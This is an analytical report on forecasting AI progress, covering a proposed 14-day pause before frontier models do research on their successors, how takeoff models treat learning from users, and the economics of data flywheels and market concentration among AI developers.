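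The proposed 14-day wait applies to AI research, not public release. A developer could sell the new model to accountants on the first day, as long as it didn't use the model for research on its successors. The wait would therefore slow the laboratory route to rapid progress that Kokotajlo expects, but not necessarily the route through ordinary work that Patel expects. It is less clear how the wait would apply if the developer trained a successor on the accountants' sessions, because the model would be doing bookkeeping rather than research, but its work would still improve the next model. Separately, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times.

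Critics think the 14-day wait is too short to achieve much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude models might be enough for AI to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, and even that may overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model with waits included and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

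The latency equation gives similar figures when applied to AI research instead of customers' use. In a research loop with k at 2.4 that would reach a given level of capability in a year without delay, a 60-day latency adds about 125 days and a 14-day latency adds about 32. The value of k was chosen to match the 60-day result, so only the 14-day figure can test the comparison. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier hope that pacing might add a year or two. In this loop, adding one year would require a wait of about 211 days for every new model, and adding two would require about 500.

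## How quantitative AI forecasting models treat adoption

The AI Futures Project's model can estimate the effect of a 60-day wait because it describes AI research in equations. Customers appear in those equations only as a source of revenue, which doesn't affect anything else in the model. Customers have a larger role in other forecasting models, where their work adds to the money available for chips. But none of the main published models represents AI systems improving by learning from their users.

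### Three loops that are easy to confuse

A better accounting assistant could lead to an even better one in three ways. More firms might subscribe, and the developer could spend their fees on chips for a larger training run. The model behind the assistant might write code and choose experiments for its successor, which requires no customers. Or the developer might train the successor on accountants' corrections.

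One company can have all three loops at once, so a forecaster can easily attribute the effects of one to another. A developer can use clients' fees to buy chips even if it promises never to train on their data, and a laboratory can automate its research without releasing anything. Only the third loop depends on deployment experience, and its limits differ from those of the other two. Money and chip factories limit the first loop, while the third is limited by the variety of customers' work and how quickly that work produces results.

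### Davidson's model and GATE

Many forecasting models measure progress by effective compute:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Software efficiency doubles when a developer can train the same model with half the computation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used this measure to ask how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require a training run of 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, and that effective compute would have to rise 10,000-fold between the two points.

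The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents a growth model of the whole economy. As AI takes over tasks, output rises, and part of that output pays for more chips. AI also takes over tasks in hardware and software research, which raises effective compute sooner. The model therefore contains both the revenue loop and the research loop. In the model, an assistant that saves bakeries money adds slightly to the output that pays for chips, but the corrections it receives have no effect.

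Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a fuller version of the revenue loop. It calculates investment in AI within the model instead of using a fixed schedule, and it includes adjustment costs that make rapid investment more expensive. Its AI inputs are compute and algorithms, with no separate stock of user data. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model with its original settings gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything), and that GATE with its median settings gives 2034. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

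### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate coding by extrapolating from current systems. It originally used METR's time horizons, and in August 2026 it added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. AI Futures Project gives a simple version in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. On Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift was 2 in August 2026 and uplift minus one doubled every five months, so after t months

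uplift − 1 = 2^(t/5)

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo put its uplift at 20, so uplift minus one has to reach 19. That takes about 21 months, which gives an arrival date in spring 2028.

After that, progress depends mostly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model's median case, if taste alone improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would be quicker than the last.

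The model uses revenue only as a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses this relationship to guess when coding will be automated. The model projects the developer's stock of chips separately, so the developer in the model would not buy any more chips if the assistant won twice as many clients.

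The model has no separate equation for data because it assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen the forecast a little, at least if developers could not fully rely on synthetic data. Kokotajlo has mentioned a possibility that could shorten it. Models learn less from each example than people do, but a developer might compensate by learning from all its deployed agents. The equations include neither idea, although Lifland adjusts the final forecast by judgement.

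METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, down from 33, and no term for users. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, the model reaches more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032.

### Daily updates in AI 2027

The scenario that made Kokotajlo's forecasts famous includes the weekly and then daily fine-tuning that he described in reply to Patel. It starts with a clumsy version in early 2027 and moves to more elegant methods by midyear.

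However, the data in the scenario comes largely from inside the laboratory. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain updates its Agent-2 model every day from January 2027, using data generated by the previous day's version. It also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 to the public at first because it wants the model for its own research. The daily updates are therefore not a data flywheel driven by customers, and the scenario would change little if OpenBrain had no users in professions such as accounting.

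### Forethought's feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also describes three loops, but different ones. In its *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI improves AI software, AI improves chip technology and AI produces more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since it only requires training new models, and chip production has the longest, since it requires new factories. If the software loop is too weak to cause runaway growth alone, it might still cause it together with one or both of the others.

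*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) considers whether a lack of data could block these loops. The objection is that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that although a trained network transfers badly to new tasks, a learning algorithm transfers well. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess and Go with the same algorithm. Forethought argues that an AI could similarly design a more efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre and then apply it to ordinary jobs.

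The AlphaZero example supports only part of this argument. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go, but it had to learn Go from scratch by playing a huge number of games in a perfect simulation. No such simulation exists for a bakery's accounts. A better algorithm would reduce the number of ledgers the assistant needed to see, perhaps to very few, but not to zero. Forethought accepts that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion.

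The table shows which loops each model contains, with a parameter or result that indicates the loop's strength where one is available.

| Model | Use brings revenue that buys compute | AI automates AI research | Use yields training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Yes, through total economic output | Yes; 10,000-fold rise in effective compute from 20% to full automation | No |
| *GATE* | Yes; investment is a result of the model | Yes | No |
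| AI Futures Project | First half only: revenue rises tenfold per 15 index points but buys no chips | Yes; each doubling takes 20% longer in the median case, from taste alone | No; data keeps pace with algorithms by assumption |
| METR, eight parameters | No | Yes; over 99% automation in late 2032 | No |
| Forethought | No; AI itself improves and produces chips | Yes; runs away if r, defined below, exceeds 1 | No; data is a possible bottleneck |

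### Adding users to a research model

Forethought's software loop is simple enough to extend by hand. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common estimate of its strength:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research inputs)

Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips stays the same. More efficient AI can then do more research on those chips. If r is above 1, improvements come faster and faster. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so growth slows.

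One version of this model sets efficiency E equal to X^r, where X is all the research done so far and grows at a rate proportional to E. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project's median ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8, although the match is rough because the project's ratio covers only improvements in taste. Its older model for *AI 2027* used a ratio of 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about 2.

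Deployment experience enters as a second stock, D, with its own returns exponent a:

E = X^r × D^a

If b is again the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% rise in E, growth runs away when

r + ab > 1

The research loop and the data loop add together, so two loops that would each slow down alone could run away in combination.

Revenue gives a rough idea of b. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the index rises by 15 points a year and revenue should rise tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that were the only source of growth in effective compute, b would be ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3. If training runs also grew fourfold a year, b would be about 0.7. Marketing and falling costs also raise revenue, and revenue isn't the same as usable data, so b could be lower.

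The next table sets b at 1 and r at 0.8. It assumes that efficiency's first doubling would take six months without any usage data, and that both stocks initially grow at the same percentage rate.

| a | r + ab | First doubling | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usage data | 0.80 | 6.0 months | 2.1 years | 12 years |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 5.5 months | 1.8 years | 8.4 years |
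| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.1 months | 1.5 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 3.9 months | 1.0 year | 2.5 years |

With the exponent a at 0.05 or 0.1, usage data brings the thousandfold gain forward by years, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. With a at 0.3, each doubling takes less time than the last. During the first doubling, the case with no usage data and the case with a at 0.1 differ by less than a month, so an observer would have trouble telling them apart until much later.

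The data term makes less difference if research would run away without it. With r at 1.25 and the same six-month start, the thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years without usage data, and 2.6, 2.3 and 1.6 years with the three exponents. Usage data therefore matters most to a forecaster who thinks the research loop is slightly too weak to run away on its own.

These exponents measure efficiency, so they can't be taken directly from pretraining curves, which measure error. Doubling compute reduces error only slightly, so an error exponent of 0.1 would correspond to a larger efficiency exponent. The calculation also ignores delays. If efficiency doubles in four months, a tax office has no time to respond to the previous version's work.

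### How quickly use can grow

The extended model lets customers' use rise in step with efficiency for as long as growth continues, but agents need chips to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity in general grew by a factor of 2.6. If every hour of an agent's work yields the same amount of usable data, and agents already use most of the capacity available to them, the industry's flow of new data cannot grow much faster than that capacity.

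This limit isn't strict. A developer can run more agents on the same chips if its model needs less computing power, and it can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. But much of the capacity won't produce deployment experience, because developers also use chips for research agents and simulated practice, and some clients won't allow training on their records.

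Suppose a developer's usage data grows 4.6-fold a year for outside reasons, such as new chips and lower prices, while the number of chips it uses for research stays fixed. With r at 0.8, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at

a × ln 4.6 ÷ (1 − r)

When a is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, efficiency rises about 1.5-fold, 2.1-fold or 10-fold a year, respectively. The research loop multiplies the data's direct contribution to the growth rate by five, because each gain from users also makes the AI a better researcher. A forecaster who left out users would therefore miss this amplification as well as their direct effect. Without new data, growth would gradually fade, so a forecaster who extended it for decades would have to explain where the chips and customers came from.

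### Why past trends cannot separate the sources

The trend in capabilities combines everything that has contributed to progress, so forecasters who extend it to avoid these assumptions can't tell from it alone how much each contribution was worth. Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually residuals. The analyst compares models from different dates, allows for the difference in training compute and attributes the remaining improvement to algorithms. If the newer model also learned from its developer's logs, that improvement is counted as algorithmic progress too.

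The residual can include large gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The data gain came from larger and better-filtered web text, not customer logs, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models. An analyst without access to the old text collections would have attributed the entire improvement to algorithms.

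The same problem affects the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues. Suppose a leading developer's usage data grew 4.6-fold a year over the same period. The growth rate of efficiency then has two parts:

ln 6 = (growth rate from research) + a × ln 4.6

Because there is one equation and two unknowns, every row of the following table fits the past equally well, but the forecasts differ if the data stops growing.

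| a | Share of past progress from usage data | Yearly gain if data stops growing | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0-fold | 216-fold |
| 0.05 | 4% | 5.6-fold | 172-fold |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.2-fold | 137-fold |
| 0.3 | 26% | 3.8-fold | 55-fold |

It is just as hard to tell from more recent evidence how much progress came from users. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. That may well be true, whatever share of the progress came from users. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which excludes anything learned in reinforcement learning. This record would miss gains from a live loop like Composer's, but it could include gains from logs added to the pretraining text, as with Grok 4.5.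 Comparing loss with benchmark scores could therefore show at which stage a model improved, but not whether customers supplied the data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that in OpenAI's figures the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had been falling by 0.156 a year since about February 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. Better algorithms, more computation, cleaner text and records of programmers at work could all help a model predict code, and the curve would look the same whichever was responsible.

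Analysts already disagree about how to divide up progress without considering users. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If effective labour and research compute both double, progress also doubles, and 45% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms, comes from the extra compute. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. Adding usage data as a third factor would change the shares again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily determine these shares.

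Fitting a more detailed model to the trend doesn't solve the problem either. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved to February 2027. Filtering can only select among explanations already in the model. If learning from users caused part of the acceleration, the filtered model would attribute that part to automated research and project that it would continue inside the laboratory.

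The mistake could affect the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Davidson discusses a similar bias from algorithms that work better at larger scale. For example, using invented numbers, a design might make small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones four times as efficient. An analyst who measures the gain after compute has grown will overestimate r for a period when chips are fixed. Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies compare models every few months, since compute grows little in between.

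Usage data could also bias r upward. If an analyst measures r as 1.2 while customers' data is growing 4.6-fold a year, and part of the sixfold gain comes from that data, the value for research alone is 1.15 when a is 0.05, 1.10 when a is 0.1 and 0.89 when a is 0.3. In the last case, an analyst using the measured value would predict runaway growth inside a laboratory, although the corrected value implies that growth will slow unless the laboratory keeps gaining new experience from its customers.

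## Economic theory of competition between firms that learn from customers

If a developer needs data from its customers' use to keep improving its AI, it has to keep those customers when a competitor offers them something better. Patel's August forecast assumes that the leader will keep them. In economists' simplified two-firm models of this kind of competition, a large lead in data often protects the leader less than it appears to, mainly because a rival with less data has more to gain from winning customers and may be willing to pay for them.

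### Hagiu and Wright's model

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms whose products improve with customer data. Their 2020 working paper of the same name gives the formulas. In each period every customer buys from one of the two firms, and all customers have the same tastes, so one firm wins the whole market. A product is worth

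s + f(N)

to each customer. Here s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and f is the learning function, which rises with N until it reaches a ceiling. Both firms have the same costs, and both know that a sale today will improve tomorrow's product.

A firm may therefore accept a loss now in return for data. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received one period from now. If a firm serves the market from now on, the long-run value of its learning is the weighted average

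V = (1 − d) × [f(N) + d·f(N+1) + d²·f(N+2) + …]

Hagiu and Wright prove that the follower wins if

s(follower) + V(follower) ≥ s(leader) + V(leader)

and that the leader wins otherwise. The winner then keeps the market in every later period, because each sale adds to its own data and nothing to the loser's. So there is a data flywheel in the model, but it doesn't automatically favour the firm with more data at the start. The market goes to whichever firm would create more value over the long run, which is also the efficient result.

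Customers may get little of that value. The winning firm can raise its price until the loser's offer is equally attractive, so the winner keeps whatever it gains by moving further ahead.

### A leader with ten times the data

Suppose two companies sell accounting assistants. Each year of data a developer has, up to ten years, makes its assistant worth another $100 a year to a bakery. The leader has ten years of data and the follower has one, so learning currently adds $1,000 a year to the value of the leader's product and $100 a year to the follower's.

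With d at 0.9, V is $1,000 for the leader and about $651 for the follower. The follower therefore wins if its assistant is worth at least $349 more a year before any learning, perhaps because it has a better base model. It would need an advantage of $900 to match the leader's product today.

The follower can make up the difference by charging less. If its advantage is $400, its assistant is still worth $500 less than the leader's in the first year. The leader will cut its price to cost, so the follower has to charge $500 below cost. This loss shrinks by $100 a year, so the follower breaks even in year six, and from year ten it charges $400 above cost. In today's money, it loses $1,314 per client over the first five years but ends up $513 ahead. With an advantage of $300, the same strategy would lose $487 overall, so the follower would not try it.

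This works only if there is a price to cut. Hagiu and Wright note that when both products are free and neither firm can pay its users, customers choose whichever product is currently better. The follower would then need the full $900. Free chatbots are close to this case.

The table changes how much data it takes to complete the learning, while keeping the total value of learning at $1,000.

| Data needed to complete the learning | Leader's lead from learning today | Advantage the follower needs |
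|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $500 | $50 |
| 10 years | $900 | $349 |
| 40 years | $225 | $219 |
| 100 years | $90 | $90 |
| 30 years, with no benefit from the first 20 | $0 | $125 |

If the learning curve flattens early, the leader's extra data adds almost nothing, and the follower needs only one more year to catch up. If it flattens very late, the leader has ten times as much data but has still learned only a tenth of what it could. The leader's position is strongest between these extremes, when it has learned nearly everything and the follower has learned very little.

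Hagiu and Wright give a simpler rule in *Is knowledge power?*: a learning curve that keeps rising protects a leader better than one that flattens early. This always holds if each year of data stays worth $100 and only the ceiling changes. Under those conditions, with a ceiling at 40 years, the follower would need an advantage of $877. A forecaster therefore has to know how much is left to learn as well as when the curve flattens.

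The last row of the table describes work in which an assistant is little use until it handles rare cases reliably, as with self-driving cars. The leader's data has no visible benefit yet, but it still protects the leader because it lets the leader reach the useful part of the curve nine years sooner.

The model also works for a power law. If quality is measured in money, the follower in the earlier example, where ten times the data raised quality by 26%, would need an advantage equal to only about 12% of its own current learning.

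### Better algorithms

A follower can also win by learning more from the same data. In the ten-year case, a follower that got 54% more value from every year of data and had a ceiling 54% higher would win without any other advantage. Learning twice as fast towards the same ceiling would not be enough, but it would reduce the advantage the follower needs from $349 to $181.

How much a better algorithm helps depends on how much data there already is. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, derived the value of n records for a simple statistical forecast, which in large samples is proportional to

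S/(1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

S is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecaster could explain with unlimited data, and better technology raises it. If S is 0.1% and the forecaster has 100 records, ten times the data multiplies the value by 5.5, and doubling S multiplies it by 3.7. With 10,000 records, ten times the data adds only 9%, while doubling S still more than doubles the value. Colla Rizzi concludes that newcomers can compete through better algorithms once a technology is mature, but that access to data matters more at the beginning. The formula covers a regression with one variable. Nobody knows whether a language model learning bookkeeping would be at the early stage or the mature one.

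### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect if each additional customer makes it more valuable to the others. Across-user learning has a similar effect, because the bakery's corrections also help a florist. Within-user learning helps only the bakery, which would lose that benefit if it switched to another product. Economists call this loss a switching cost.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the same formula decides the winner in both cases, but the winner's profits differ. Suppose neither assistant has an advantage before learning, so the leader keeps the market. With across-user learning, a bakery that left on its own would get a product whose learning is worth $100 a year, and the bakery could not improve it. The leader can therefore charge $900 a year above cost, which has a present value of $9,000 per client.

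With within-user learning, the bakery could train the follower's assistant on its own books. That learning would be worth $6,513 in today's money, compared with $10,000 if the bakery stays with the leader, so the leader can earn only $3,487. Pooling is more profitable because no single customer can take the benefit elsewhere.

*Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. A version customised for a company improves as employees use it, but those improvements don't reach the general model, so they create switching costs. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes the memory of AI assistants as a network effect that leads to a winner-take-all market. By Hagiu and Wright's definitions, that is a mistake unless the developer also uses what the assistant remembers about one person to help others.

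Across-user learning is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect. People join a social network because other people are there, whereas users of an assistant don't care who else uses it as long as it works. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, add that a firm can buy data more easily than it can acquire customers. A developer must also keep working to turn data into improvements, while new members make a marketplace more valuable with little effort from its operator.

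If customers can switch freely each period and the product reflects only past data, they can ignore what other customers will do next. But if the assistant improves during the year they have paid for, they have to guess which firm other customers will choose. In the ten-year example, the follower then needs an advantage of $287 if customers settle on the choice that is best for all of them, and $349 if they expect each other to stay with the leader.

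Customers' beliefs about what others will choose also matter when a product learns in both ways. Suppose two free assistants start with no data, pooled learning is worth $300 a year, and personal learning is worth $100 a year after the first year. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the better-known company, its rival has to be $90 a year better to be sure of winning. The $90 is the smaller learning value, $100, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. If either kind of learning were worth nothing, beliefs would make no difference.

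### Data sharing and privacy rules

Forcing a leader to share its data can help or hurt customers. In a hypothetical case, a law gives the follower all of the leader's data after one year. The baseline for comparing each offer is the leader's untrained assistant sold at cost.

If the follower's advantage is $200, the leader would keep the market without the law and charge a price that left each client only $300 a year better off. With the law, the follower wins the market from the second year, and clients are $1,000 a year better off.

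If the advantage is $400, the follower would have won anyway by selling below cost, and clients would have been $1,000 better off from the start. Once it expects free data, it has no reason to take those losses, so it waits. The leader keeps the market for another year, and clients are only $500 better off that year. Hagiu and Wright conclude that sharing helps customers if the follower is far enough behind.

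Privacy rules can protect a leader for a related reason. If half of all clients refuse to let developers train on their records, a leader that has finished learning loses nothing, but the follower learns at half speed. In the example, the advantage the follower needs rises from $349 to $518.

### Serving today's users or learning from them

Hagiu and Wright assume that every sale teaches a firm the same amount. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) lets firms choose between giving each user the option that looks best and trying a less certain one to learn from it. For example, an accounting assistant could lay out the yearly accounts in its usual way or test a new layout that might be clearer or might annoy the accountant.

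Each firm in the simulations had ten options of unknown quality and saw results only from its own users. A "greedy" firm always chose the option that looked best so far. An exploring firm used Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Two thousand users arrived one at a time, and each went to the firm whose last 100 users had the better average result.

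Exploring is the better strategy for a firm on its own, but under competition it can lose a firm most of the market. In one set of simulations, where the options varied widely in quality and each firm started with 20 guaranteed users, the exploring firm won only 31% of the market against a greedy rival. Its early experiments hurt its reputation, so it lost the users it needed to learn from. On average, after only 68 of the 2,000 users had chosen, the rest all chose the same firm. With 250 guaranteed users, the exploring firm won 72% of the market. It also beat its rival with only 20 guaranteed users when one option was clearly better than nine equal ones.

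An early start solves the problem because a firm can experiment while users have no alternative. Every type of entrant got at most 12% of the market against an exploring leader with a head start of 200 users, compared with 17% to 30% against a greedy leader with the same head start. When Aridor and colleagues erased the reputation that the exploring leader had built during its head start and left it only the data, entrants still got no more than 15%.

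In these simulations, a small lead in data grows into control of the market, which supports Patel's August forecast more than Hagiu and Wright's model does. The main reason for the difference is that the simulated firms compete only on quality, so a follower cannot offer a discount to users who put up with its experiments. Aridor and colleagues suggest that prices might prevent the spiral. Developers may also need less exploration than the simulated firms, because an accountant's correction contains the right answer, whereas a simulated firm learns nothing about the options it did not try. The simulations fit better when feedback gives only a verdict without the right answer, such as a query from the tax office.

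### Old data loses its value

Ten years of a leader's records may also be worth less than ten times as much as one recent year of them. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly Reddit posts lose their value for training. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on posts from one date, tested how well it predicted later posts, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same accuracy. If 50 megabytes of new posts did as well as 100 megabytes of old ones, the old posts had lost half their value.

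The half-life was 3.0 years for world news, 4.6 for politics, 12.8 for technology and 8.2 for Reddit as a whole. The estimate for history was 169 years, but this extrapolates far beyond the roughly six years of posts it is based on. The decline was also uneven, with political posts from 2012 losing most of their value in 2015, as the American presidential campaign began.

Suppose the leader has collected data at a steady rate for ten years and the follower has collected it at the same rate for one year. The leader then loses all its customers, while the follower keeps collecting data at the same rate. The table shows how much the leader's old data protects it.

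| Half-life of the data | Leader's useful data as a multiple of the follower's | Time until the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Data never ages | 10 | 9 years |
| 8.2 years (all of Reddit) | 7.1 | 4.7 years |
| 3.0 years (world news) | 4.3 | 2.3 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2 months |

Rules on repairs and equipment may change slowly, but records of how users react to a particular model can become outdated within weeks, as Meta found with its chat characters. Starting to collect such records before competitors do gives a firm very little advantage.

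Ageing data does not help a follower with fewer users, however. If the leader gets ten times as much new data each year as the follower, it will eventually hold ten times as much useful data, whatever the half-life. Valavi and colleagues therefore argue that when data ages quickly, firms should compete for users and engagement, and they warn that this could concentrate the market.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competition between AI developers as a flywheel, in which usage data improves a product and the better product attracts more users, who generate more data. It adds the assumption that data loses value as it ages. In the model, several similar firms can coexist when this feedback is weak. Above a certain strength, that balance becomes unstable and one firm takes the market.

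### Assumptions that fit AI developers poorly

In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms learn only from their own customers, but AI developers can also learn from each other. They can copy a training method after a competitor publishes it or an employee changes jobs. They can also ask a competitor's model thousands of questions and train on the answers, which passes on some of what the competitor learned from its customers without revealing those customers' records. Common skills transfer this way more easily than rare ones, because the imitator has to think of the right questions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that chooses how openly to release its technology. Openness makes a later rival's product cheaper to run, and beyond a certain level of openness the developer loses its customer to that rival.

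Developers can also buy data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues that newcomers can already get what they need from thriving data markets. This argument is more convincing for a static corpus than for deployment experience. Hagiu and Wright cite the founder of x.ai, whose software agent arranged meetings by email. The founder was not worried about Google's huge stores of emails and calendars, because they contained no examples of an agent negotiating with a person. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) likewise finds that market power increasingly comes more from controlling how new data is generated than from accumulating datasets.

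Even when every firm can buy data, users may not benefit. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) simulated 18 competing prediction services with budgets to buy records from users. The average service became more accurate, but on one insurance dataset the accuracy of the services users chose fell from 87.5% to 81.4%. Without purchases, the services had specialised in different kinds of user, so people could find one that suited them. Purchases made the services more alike. The services were small classifiers, but the result shows an effect that Hagiu and Wright's model leaves out. Their model assumes that all customers want the same thing, so a follower cannot survive by serving one group of customers better than anyone else.

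The economic model also covers only one market, whereas a general AI model works in many. A developer with few accounting clients might have millions of users in law or programming, and some of what it learned from them could carry over to accounting. If those lessons were as useful as three extra years of bookkeeping data, the advantage the developer needs to displace the leader in the ten-year example would fall from $349 to $178. This transfer makes a lead in any one occupation less secure, but it favours the developer with the most users overall, which could take over one occupation after another.

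## What the AI market shows about first-mover advantage and concentration

Patel predicts in an August 2026 essay that learning from deployment will concentrate the AI industry. Under this prediction, the leader's advantage will grow, customers will find it hard to leave, and developers will subsidise users who allow training on their sessions. The AI market since 2023 provides a partial test, because some companies have had far more users or data than their rivals.

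Switching between AI developers is easy now. Patel notes that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Amodei had told Patel that AI developers could earn high margins as cloud providers do, even though cloud services are much alike. Patel replies that cloud margins are high because moving to another provider is slow and expensive. If a model had spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, and the developer could charge accordingly. Patel expects companies to foresee this lock-in and often accept it, because otherwise their model wouldn't improve.

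The main evidence against this is Patel's own observation in December 2025 that earlier supposed flywheels had done little to reduce competition. Patel suspected that something had cancelled out every lead so far, perhaps staff changing jobs, rumours or reverse engineering.

### Users and rankings since 2023

OpenAI began with a large lead in both users and quality. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, 39% through OpenAI itself and 30% through Microsoft, while Google had 7%. The paper also reports that the lead in quality disappeared quickly. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on users' choices between two models' replies.

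On this leaderboard, a model that scores Δ points more than another should win a comparison with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model was then 37 points ahead of Google's, so it should have beaten it 55% of the time. It was 54 points ahead of Anthropic's, which came fourth, and should have beaten that model 58% of the time. It was 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which it should have beaten 71% of the time. The gain from a year and a half of progress was nearly three times the gap between first place and fourth.

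The next table compares user numbers with rankings. The user figures for 2023 and 2026 come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The 2026 scores are from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the July scores, and Willison (2026) reports the October scores in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The tests in the index change between versions, so scores from different months are not comparable.

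| Period | Users | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT: 100 million a week within a year of launch | GPT-4 clearly ahead |
| November 2024 | OpenAI well ahead | OpenAI 1340, Google 1303, xAI 1290, Anthropic 1286 (LMSYS) |
| 2025 | ChatGPT: 500 million a week in April | Three leaders overtaking each other every month or so |
| Mid-2026 | ChatGPT 1.1 billion a month, Gemini 662 million, Claude 245 million (May estimates) | Claude Fable 5 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 (July) |
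| Autumn 2026 | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion a week in late September | Claude Opus 5.5 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55; Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 53 (October) |

A large number of users is probably not enough to produce the best model. In 2026, ChatGPT had about 4.5 times as many users as Claude, but Anthropic had the top-ranked model in both July and October. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, faster than any other assistant, because Meta put it into WhatsApp and Instagram. Moonshot, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, still ranked above Meta.

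The number of users is a poor measure of deployment experience. Anthropic earned its high revenue with less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users, so its customers were presumably giving Claude more valuable work. Patel's argument is about hard work with plenty of feedback, and Anthropic may have led in that kind of work. The rankings are evidence against a flywheel driven by the number of users, but they don't rule out one driven by programmers who use a model all day.

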